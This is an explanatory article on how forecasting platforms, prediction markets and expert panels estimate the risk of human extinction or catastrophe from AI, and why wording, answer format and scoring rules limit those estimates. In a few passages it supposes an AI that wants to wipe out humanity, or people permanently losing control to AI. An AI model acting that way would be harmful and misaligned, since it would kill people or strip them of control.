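# Can forecasting platforms and prediction markets estimate the risk of human extinction from AI?

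## What forecasting platforms say about AI and human extinction

Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert panels collect probabilities for future events from many people and publish a combined figure. Most of their questions are about elections, sport, company news or new products, and get an answer within months or a few years. A handful are about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by some date, usually 2100.

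Readers see such figures alongside the personal estimates of P(doom), short for "probability of doom", that people in the AI industry give in posts and interviews. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes two. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Forecasting platforms at least attach their numbers to a written question with a date, and they usually show how many people answered it.

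### An ordinary question from opening to resolution

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. On Manifold, a site that hosts such markets, a user named James Dillard opened a typical one on whether Stripe, a payments company, and Shopify, which hosts online shops, would merge by the end of 2025. Whoever opens a market also sets its deadline and the rule for settling it. If the price is 5%, a YES share costs 0.05 units of the site's currency and pays 1 unit if the companies merge, while a NO share costs 0.95 and pays 1 unit if they do not. A trader who thinks the true chance is 10% expects a YES share to return 0.10 on average, so she buys YES, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% buys NO, which pushes it down. The price is therefore a rough summary of what the traders believe, with more weight on those who stake more. Eleven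 people traded in this market, and its last price was 1%. The companies did not merge by the deadline, and the market resolved, meaning it received its official answer.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, would handle the same question without bets. Each user enters a probability and can update it as news comes in, and the site combines these into a single community prediction. Once the answer is known, Metaculus scores every forecaster. If the event doesn't happen, a user who said 3% scores better than one who said 30%. For an expert panel, researchers choose the respondents, send them a questionnaire and usually report the median, the answer with half of the respondents above it and half below.

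Even ordinary questions can be hard to resolve. In a user-created market on Manifold (2024) about the risk figures in a survey of AI researchers, the creator had to decide which year's survey counted, and in March 2026 extended the deadline because the results were not yet out. Metaculus sometimes annuls questions. It may also record an answer well after the event, so Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and AI systems, dates each question by the day Metaculus recorded the result.

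### Who does the forecasting

Anyone can register on Metaculus and choose which questions to answer, so one community prediction may draw on twenty times as many forecasters as another. Manifold is open in the same way. Every question there has a market in mana, a play currency that users cannot cash out, though in early 2025 selected questions also had a second market with cash prizes. When Ihor Kendiukhov created a series of markets on extinction, a commenter replied that traders in many of them cannot benefit if their shares resolve YES, and that the markets therefore work as "mana-weighted polls".

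The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs forecasting studies. Its main project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that FRI's *Introducing LEAP* presented in November 2025. LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, there are over 330 experts, including computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. The 60 superforecasters are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier geopolitical tournaments, including one sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, and FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

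LEAP's headline numbers are medians, and the experts' forecasts differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty each expert reports about their own answer.

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also asked AI models questions about catastrophe. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes the median answer from four leading models, one from each model family. FRI began with two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

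### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A figure for "AI doom" may refer to any of three outcomes.

Some question writers count any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, so their questions would resolve as YES even if a few thousand people survived.

FRI defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would be over 800 million people at today's population. For comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. A global catastrophe could still leave more than seven billion survivors.

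An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part is hard to define. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, FRI's Josh Rosenberg explained that one FRI study counted extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (about a hundredth of its 2022 level) or world population stayed below one million. Other authors include permanent disempowerment, in which people lose control over what happens to them, even if nobody is killed.

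Sudden extinction falls under all three headings, so a consistent forecaster never gives extinction a higher probability than either of the broader outcomes.

### The latest estimates

jzima (2017) posted the oldest of the questions, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, on Metaculus in November 2017 without naming a cause. Users have since added only one factor as a reason for a higher forecast, the possibility of an AI that is smarter than humans and wants to wipe them out. In August 2024, lbiii (2024) asked a narrower question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. Metaculus users also forecast what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. In June 2026, 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave AI a 25% chance of being the cause.

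LEAP's figures come from its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), respondents gave one answer assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is at most a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it equals or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical work. FRI also reported an estimate without either assumption.

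Another row comes from a survey of attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers publicly.

| Event and deadline | Who answered | Date of estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause, before 2100 | About 1,700 Metaculus users, on the question by jzima | November 2025 | 1% |
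| AI causes the population to fall below 5,000, before 2100 | 76 Metaculus users, on the question by lbiii | October 2025 | 2% |
| AI wipes out humanity, before 2100 | 814 Manifold traders, in the market by Dillard | June 2026 | 14% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100, if progress is slow | Median LEAP expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| The same, by 2100, with no assumption about progress | Median LEAP expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 5% |
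| The same, by 2100, if progress is rapid | Median LEAP expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 10% |
| The same, by 2100, with no assumption about progress | Median of four AI models, Forecasting Research Institute | September 2026 | 12.3% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | Median LEAP expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 10% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Median of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 25% |

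The rows describe different events, so the last column does not show that the risk lies somewhere between 1% and 25%. The LEAP experts were not forecasting extinction, and most global catastrophes would stop well short of it. Metaculus users seem to agree. They give a 35% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction. Together, those figures imply that about one in 35 such disasters would end in extinction, although different people answered the two questions.

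The 25% estimate from the summit covers disempowerment as well as death. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control. The survey's organisers also warned that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

Some of the gaps are harder to explain by differences in definition. Metaculus and Manifold both have a question on whether AI will destroy humanity before 2100, with slightly different thresholds, and the forecasts are 2% and 14% respectively. Metaculus also has a higher forecast for extinction by AI than for extinction by any cause, which cannot be right if extinction is defined the same way in both questions. Estimates can also vary more within a group than between groups. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December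 2024 survey of AI researchers on extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, but a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. At the summit, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

### Why these forecasts are a special case

People normally trust forecasts because someone checks them. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of LEAP, made vague experts accountable by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. The wait was short for Stripe and Shopify. The Metaculus question on extinction closes on January 2, 2100, when most of the people who have answered it will be dead. If the true answer is YES, no one will be left to score the forecasts. A NO would do little to show whether 1% or 14% was the better forecast, because events with either probability usually don't happen.

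Whether such a forecast is "reliable" depends on which of three things the word means.

A forecasting source is usually called accurate if it is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events to which it gives a 10% chance happen. Checking this requires many resolved questions. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Even if that is true, the claim can be based only on markets that have resolved. An error of four points is small for an election but larger than Metaculus's entire estimate of the risk of extinction by AI.

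It can also mean stable, in that a different method or set of respondents would give about the same answer. We can test this without waiting until 2100. The median LEAP expert gives 10% to a global catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute's AI models give 19%. Metaculus users give 35% to very nearly the same event, a population fall of at least 10% within five years. The models also differ among themselves. For a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, Opus 5 gives 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gives 7.5%. Even if the figures agreed, they could all be wrong, because people and models that draw on the same arguments can make the same mistakes. But disagreement on this scale means that each figure partly reflects who was asked and how.

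A forecast can also be judged by whether it is useful for a decision. Accuracy isn't enough for that, and it isn't always necessary. Harford retells the case of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been no help, because the planners had not thought about whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. A reader of Hanania, on the other hand, argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. If that is right, a government could act on a very imprecise number.

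The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They object that extinction probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that officials see, do not come from a validated model or method. Officials who restrict what people may do have to be able to tell them why, and in their view a forecast of 10% is not a reason until the forecasters can explain how they arrived at it. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

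## How wording and answer format change the estimate

Readers should check what question forecasters were asked, and in what format they answered, before relying on a published probability. Either can change the figure a great deal, even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

### The Ragnarök series

Metaculus' Ragnarök questions split the risk of a disaster into steps. For AI, users forecast whether a global catastrophe will happen before 2100, whether AI will be the cause if one happens, and whether a catastrophe caused by AI would reduce the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity.

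In late 2025, 413 forecasters gave the catastrophe a 35% chance, 433 gave AI a 27% chance of being the cause, and 299 gave a 26% chance to a fall of 95% or more. The last figure appears next to a related question, Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). The calculation is:

0.35 × 0.27 × 0.26 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

The first two factors give about a 9.5% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, nearly twice the median LEAP expert's 5%. With the June 2026 forecast of a 25% chance that AI is the cause, the final product is 2.3%.

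These small changes hardly matter. The Metaculus catastrophe forecast has also been fairly steady, at 30% in October 2024 and 35% later. The forecast for a 95% fall has moved much more. The table shows four of its past values and the product each would give, with the other two steps kept at 35% and 27%.

| Who had answered the 95% question | Chance of a fall of 95% or more | Product of the three steps |
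|---|---|---|
| 226 Metaculus users | 68% | 6.4% |
| 230 Metaculus users | 57% | 5.4% |
| 241 Metaculus users | 45% | 4.3% |
| 299 Metaculus users | 26% | 2.5% |

The Metaculus forecast was still 65% in September 2024, so most of this drop seems to have happened within about a year. The same multiplication would have given a risk more than twice as high then as in October 2025, almost entirely because of one question with fewer than 300 forecasters.

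The median on that question moves easily because the answers are so far apart. As the number of forecasters rose from 226 to 230, the median fell by 11 points, while the mean fell by only 4.5, from 60% to 55.5%. Some of the earlier forecasters may also have changed their answers. When the median was 45%, Metaculus displayed a range of 13% to 86% around it. On AI as the cause of a catastrophe, Metaculus at one point showed a median of 30% and a range of 10% to 66.6%. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges by the 35% estimate for a catastrophe gives a risk of about 0.5%, and using the high ends gives 20%.

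### Do Metaculus' own figures agree?

The 2.5% from the Ragnarök series and the forecasts on Metaculus' direct questions are all for different events, though the figures look close. The forecast is 2% on lbiii's question about AI cutting humanity below 5,000 people, and 1% on jzima's question about extinction from any cause.

A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, and the population would have to shrink by another factor of 80,000 to reach 5,000. In a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about FRI's research plans, Vasco Grilo guessed that many people who forecast a population below 5,000 are imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 survivors.

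If the 2.5% and the 2% are both right, about four in five AI disasters that kill 95% of humanity go on to kill nearly everyone else. On a similar question, Metaculus users give a much lower chance, 22%, that extinction follows within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million, although only 44 people have answered. Applying that 22% to the Ragnarök result gives about 0.5% for extinction by AI, a quarter of the figure on lbiii's question. The higher figure may be defensible, because the 22% covers disasters of every kind, and an AI that wanted people dead could keep looking for survivors, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter.

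The 2% is harder to reconcile with the 1%. For both to be right, some people would have to survive until 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI cuts humanity below 5,000, and in more than half if pandemics, nuclear war or anything else adds to the risk of extinction. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because a displayed 1% could be almost 1.5% and a displayed 2% could be just over 1.5%.

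Metaculus forecasts on related questions are also hard to reconcile. Users give a 2% chance that humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work. This fits with a 1% risk of extinction before 2100 only if there is about an even chance that AGI won't arrive before the mid-2090s. Yet users' median forecast for the date of an AI catastrophe, assuming one happens this century, was April 2036.

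So the definitions can barely reconcile the figures, and only under assumptions that few of the forecasters are likely to have made. A simpler explanation is that different people answered each question. Suppose the optimists on a site give a 2% chance to a global catastrophe caused by AI, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, while the pessimists give 30% and 60%. The optimists' overall risk estimate is then 0.1% and the pessimists' is 18%. If mostly optimists forecast whether the catastrophe will happen, and mostly pessimists forecast how bad it would be, the published figures are 2% and 60%. Their product is 1.2%, which matches neither group's estimate.

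Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so different questions may attract people with different views. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe far-fetched, for example, has little reason to estimate how many people it would kill. Users may also change their minds and update their answer to one question but not the others.

Inconsistent answers also appear in surveys where organisers assign the questions. In 2022 the research project AI Impacts asked some machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people fail to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so its probability should be lower. But the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. Chance may explain this, since many respondents chose 5% or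 10% and a few different answers could move the median from one to the other.

The choice of deadline can matter even more. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). FRI had brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including cases in which AI kills at least half of humanity and leaves the rest much worse off. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, but anyone who saw only the forecasts for 2100 would conclude that the sceptics thought AI was nearly harmless.

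### Percentages and odds

Answer format can change the estimate more than any of these differences in wording. The main evidence comes from a survey that FRI ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

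For comparison, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Most came from the UK and the US, according to FRI's Bridget Williams. FRI first asked them for estimates as percentages, and the medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether FRI had learned anything from the superforecasters and experts that it could not have learned from random people online.

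FRI then surveyed the same group again with a different answer format. It gave respondents a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100.

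| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means an average of 160 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government weighing the costs and benefits of regulating AI would reach opposite conclusions from the two estimates, although the same people gave both.

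Even when surveys ask for percentages, the public's answers vary. In an earlier poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities (2024), the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, more than seven times the median in FRI's survey. The two organisations surveyed different groups, so the gap may be unrelated to format.

### Why the public's answers fell

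FRI changed two things at once, the unit of the answer and the examples. Either could have caused the drop.

One explanation is that percentages push estimates up. Most people use percentages for things that might well happen, such as rain or a candidate's victory, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may therefore write 1% or 2% without meaning anything as precise as one chance in 100 or 50. Karger believes people who give a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked her for the probability that AI causes human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

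The other explanation is that the examples pulled the estimates down through anchoring. People tend to give an answer close to a number they have just seen, even if it has little to do with the question. A list that includes chances of one in several million suggests that answers of this size are normal. FRI tested this in a later round by removing the least likely events from the list. Karger said that several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Their answers therefore depended on where the list ended. He pointed out that they may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low.

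The two explanations are compatible. Many respondents probably thought extinction was very unlikely but had no particular number in mind, so they used whatever the form offered to say so, which was 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on the other. If so, the second answer measures their beliefs no better than the first. Respondents may also have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their earlier answers had been too high.

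An experiment could separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. Some respondents would give percentages after seeing the same rare events, such as lightning (about 0.0003%). Others would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only likely events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group gave tiny numbers, the examples would be the cause. FRI's later round partly did this by changing the examples and keeping the format, but it did not test a change in format alone.

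Expressing a risk as odds can affect how large it seems. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers who compare a chance of 1 in 500 with a chance of 1 in 700 may think the second is greater because 700 is the larger number. For probabilities below 1%, frequencies can be clearer than percentages, but only if they all use the same denominator, such as 100,000. A respondent asked to fill in the X in "1 in X" could make the same mistake and write a large number to express a large risk.

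The survey undermines at least one argument for trusting the experts' figures, which is that ordinary people, superforecasters and experts all gave estimates of extinction by AI within a factor of ten of each other. The public's figure moved by a factor of 600,000 when FRI changed the form, so its closeness to the other two is not much evidence for any of them.

### Are experts and superforecasters less affected?

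Many of the experts in the tournament had thought about extinction for years and arrived with a number in mind, so the form of the question probably influenced them less. Superforecasters may also be less affected, because they work with probabilities all the time and should know that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same.

The tournament forecasts also show that answering in percentages did not keep everyone between 1% and 99%, since some participants gave much smaller numbers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the write-up of the summit survey, left out seven tournament participants and found that the 5th percentile of the remaining estimates for extinction by AI was slightly below one in a million and the 95th was 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the same tournament, found that the lowest estimates above zero were lower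 for AI than for nuclear war.

The fact that some participants wrote one in a million is weaker evidence than it looks, because those who wrote 0.5% or 3% might still have answered differently on a different form. The effect on the public was also so large that a much smaller effect on superforecasters would still matter. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 100, their estimate for AI would drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 26,000. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars, where they rarely had to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

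Giving experts and superforecasters both forms would test how much the form affects their estimates. Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not done this but might in the future. Until someone does, it is reasonable to assume that these groups are less affected than the public, but nobody knows by how much.

### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people misjudge small probabilities. Morris explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but tend to give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A survey on extinction asks people to think about such an event, which is a reason to suspect that its results are too high.

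If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, it is not clear what a policymaker should do with either number. Morris mentions that some supporters of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious dangers even when the evidence is uncertain, would treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. Stan Pinsent replied in a comment that people probably write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% more often than the reverse, because they seldom think about chances as small as 0.000001%. If he is right, the cautious rule would add to an error that already makes the risk look too big.

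In 2023, FRI planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge very unlikely events, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It was also trying out comparisons, in which forecasters first say whether extinction is more or less likely than, for example, being struck by lightning, and then give a number. Pinsent suggested letting people choose an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down. He also proposed showing them what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts the risk from all biological threats at 1% and the risk from natural pandemics at 0.8% is implying that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and might want to reconsider.

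By the time of Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, FRI had begun a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a researcher who works with the institute. It asks people to estimate the chances of rare events whose frequencies are known from official statistics. In the interview, Karger had Rodriguez estimate the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, with options from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Because the answers are known, researchers can ask the same question in several formats and see which one produces the smallest errors. They can also test whether people do better when they think carefully or when they give their first guess, which Karger said nobody knew. With a few hundred participants at that point, some formats were producing more accurate answers, but Karger was not sure the result would hold up. FRI does not appear to have published the full results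 since.

Asking about deaths from stings makes it possible to test whether forecasters can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 without a huge number of resolved questions. But people die from stings every year, so a forecaster can reason from cases she has heard of, while human extinction has no past cases. An experiment like Atanasov's could identify the format that distorts people's answers least, and FRI could then use that format with experts and superforecasters, but the experiment could not show that the beliefs behind their answers are correct.

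## How forecasts are scored, and what scores can show about rare events

When a question resolves, platforms use a scoring rule to give each forecast a score based on its probability and the outcome. They rank users by these scores and cite the scores as evidence of accuracy. Given enough questions, scores separate good forecasters from bad ones, but for events with a chance of 1% or less, this takes hundreds or thousands of questions.

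### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If q is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions does better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, than by entering percentages at random, which scores 0.33 on average.

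The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln q if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

It is never above zero, and higher is better. The 80% forecast earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a log score has no lower limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 99.9% scores 0.009 higher than a forecast of 99% if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it doesn't.

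### Why honesty is the best strategy

Both rules are strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One would award each user the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Metaculus works through the example of rolling a six with a fair die, which has a chance of about 17%. A user who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, but one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does best, averaging −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.51 for one of 30%.

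For the Brier score, the proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability she reports. She expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p, and of q² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't change it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if she reports p. If she believes 20% but reports 30%, she adds 0.01 to her expected penalty.

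For the log score, she expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, and that point is the maximum. Misreporting costs her:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This cost depends on the ratio between belief and report, whereas the Brier cost depends on the gap in percentage points.

Marking forecasts right or wrong by whether they fell on the correct side of 50% is also proper, but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a rule can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Forecasts of a 0.38% and a 30% chance of extinction would get the same mark.

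### Brier and log scores near zero

The Brier score adds the same amount to the expected penalty for a one-point error whether the true chance of an event is 1% or 50%. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0% adds 0.0001 and a forecast of 2.5% adds about 0.0002, so a forecaster who thinks the event is impossible gets a better expected score than one who thinks it is unlikely. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from similar examples that nobody should use the score to choose between forecasts of very rare events, because it encourages people to predict tiny probabilities or zero.

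Under the log score, a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) favors the log score for rare events such as droughts in the UK, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) argues that the Brier score may suit situations where overconfidence is less dangerous, but overconfidence about extinction is dangerous.

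But the log score has the same weakness as the Brier score as long as the event doesn't happen. Its heavy penalty for overconfidence applies only when a question resolves YES, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts.

### How Metaculus scores its users

Metaculus bases all its current scores on the log score. One of its main goals is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences, and Metaculus believes log scores are better for that purpose.

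The baseline score compares a forecast with chance. A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0, and a perfect forecast would earn 100. The values Metaculus publishes fit the formula 100 × (1 + log₂ r), where r is the probability the user gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Across the yes-or-no questions that had resolved by November 2023, the median score was +17.

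Nearly everyone gets a high baseline score on an easy question. The peer score corrects for this by comparing users with each other. It is 100 times the average difference between one user's log score and every other user's on the same question. The peer scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus ranks users in tournaments by the sum of their peer scores.

Baseline and peer scores are averaged over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast that stands for a week counts seven times as much as one that stands for a day. The time before a user's first forecast is scored as 0. A spot score uses only the forecast standing at a particular moment, normally when Metaculus reveals the community prediction.

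If a question resolves early, Metaculus gives each remaining day a score of zero and includes those days in the average. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve YES on any day but NO only in 2030. Without the zeros, users could improve their scores by entering nearly 100% at first, when only a YES is possible, and lowering it towards the end. The same is true of extinction questions, which can resolve NO only at the deadline.

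Metaculus also accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst possible baseline score to −897. A user who agreed with the public's answer of 1 in 30 million in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would have to enter a number 30,000 times higher. The lower limit would raise a mean forecast, but it doesn't affect the median unless at least half the users want to go below it.

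### Calibration and discrimination

A score combines several qualities of a forecaster in one number. A calibration curve shows one of them. To draw it, sort the resolved questions by the probability the forecaster gave and work out what share of each group happened. Here is an invented record of 50 questions:

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
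| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Two of these four points are 10 percentage points off the diagonal, but this is weak evidence of poor calibration because the groups are so small. For example, if ten independent events each have a 30% chance, four or more of them will happen about 35% of the time.

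In 2023, Peter Mühlbacher and two colleagues at Metaculus examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. They simulated the outcomes many times, assuming that the community prediction was perfectly calibrated. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the community prediction got a worse Brier score than it had in reality. The three concluded that they had too little data to say whether the community was well calibrated on AI.

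Good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. In the invented record, 20 of the 50 events happened. Someone who gave 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would be no help in telling which events were coming. The ability to do that is called discrimination. She would have a Brier score of 0.24, while the forecaster in the table has 0.156, even though his calibration is slightly worse. His score breaks down as follows:

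0.156 = 0.24 + 0.004 − 0.088

Anyone could score 0.24 by always giving the base rate. The forecaster's imperfect calibration adds 0.004 to that score, and his discrimination subtracts 0.088.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* calculates that always forecasting 36.5%, the share of Metaculus' yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved YES, would have earned a Brier score of 0.232. A forecaster can therefore beat the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50% without knowing anything about the individual questions.

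Measuring discrimination requires some events that happened and some that didn't. A record of extinction questions can never contain both.

### Comparing 0.38% with 3%

Suppose one person gave extinction by AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, like the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, and another gave it 3%, like the median expert. They would score as follows:

| Score | Forecast of 0.38% | Forecast of 3% |
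|---|---|---|
| Brier, no extinction | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| Brier, extinction | 0.992 | 0.941 |
| Log, no extinction | −0.004 | −0.030 |
| Log, extinction | −5.57 | −3.51 |
| Metaculus baseline, no extinction | +99.5 | +95.6 |
| Metaculus baseline, extinction | −704 | −406 |

If humanity survives, both forecasters get excellent scores. The 0.38% forecast's Brier score is about 60 times lower, and so better, but that ratio doesn't measure how strongly survival favors that forecast over the other.

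Log scores give a better measure. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, the sum of a forecaster's log scores shows how probable her forecasts made the full set of actual outcomes. The person at 0.38% gave survival a probability of 99.62%, and the person at 3% gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then put the lower one at 50.7%.

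More questions would help, because the factors multiply when the questions are independent. Suppose the same two people gave 0.38% and 3% on a long series of unrelated questions, and none of the events happened. It would take about 113 questions for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by a factor of 20:

1.027¹¹³ ≈ 20

The chance that none of the 113 events will happen is 65% if each has a true probability of 0.38%, but about 3.2%, or 20 times lower, if that probability is 3%.

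But even if the lower forecast is exactly right, there is a 35% chance that at least one of the events will happen. A single event resolving YES would favour the 3% forecast over the lower one by a factor of 7.9, enough to cancel out the evidence from about 78 events resolving NO.

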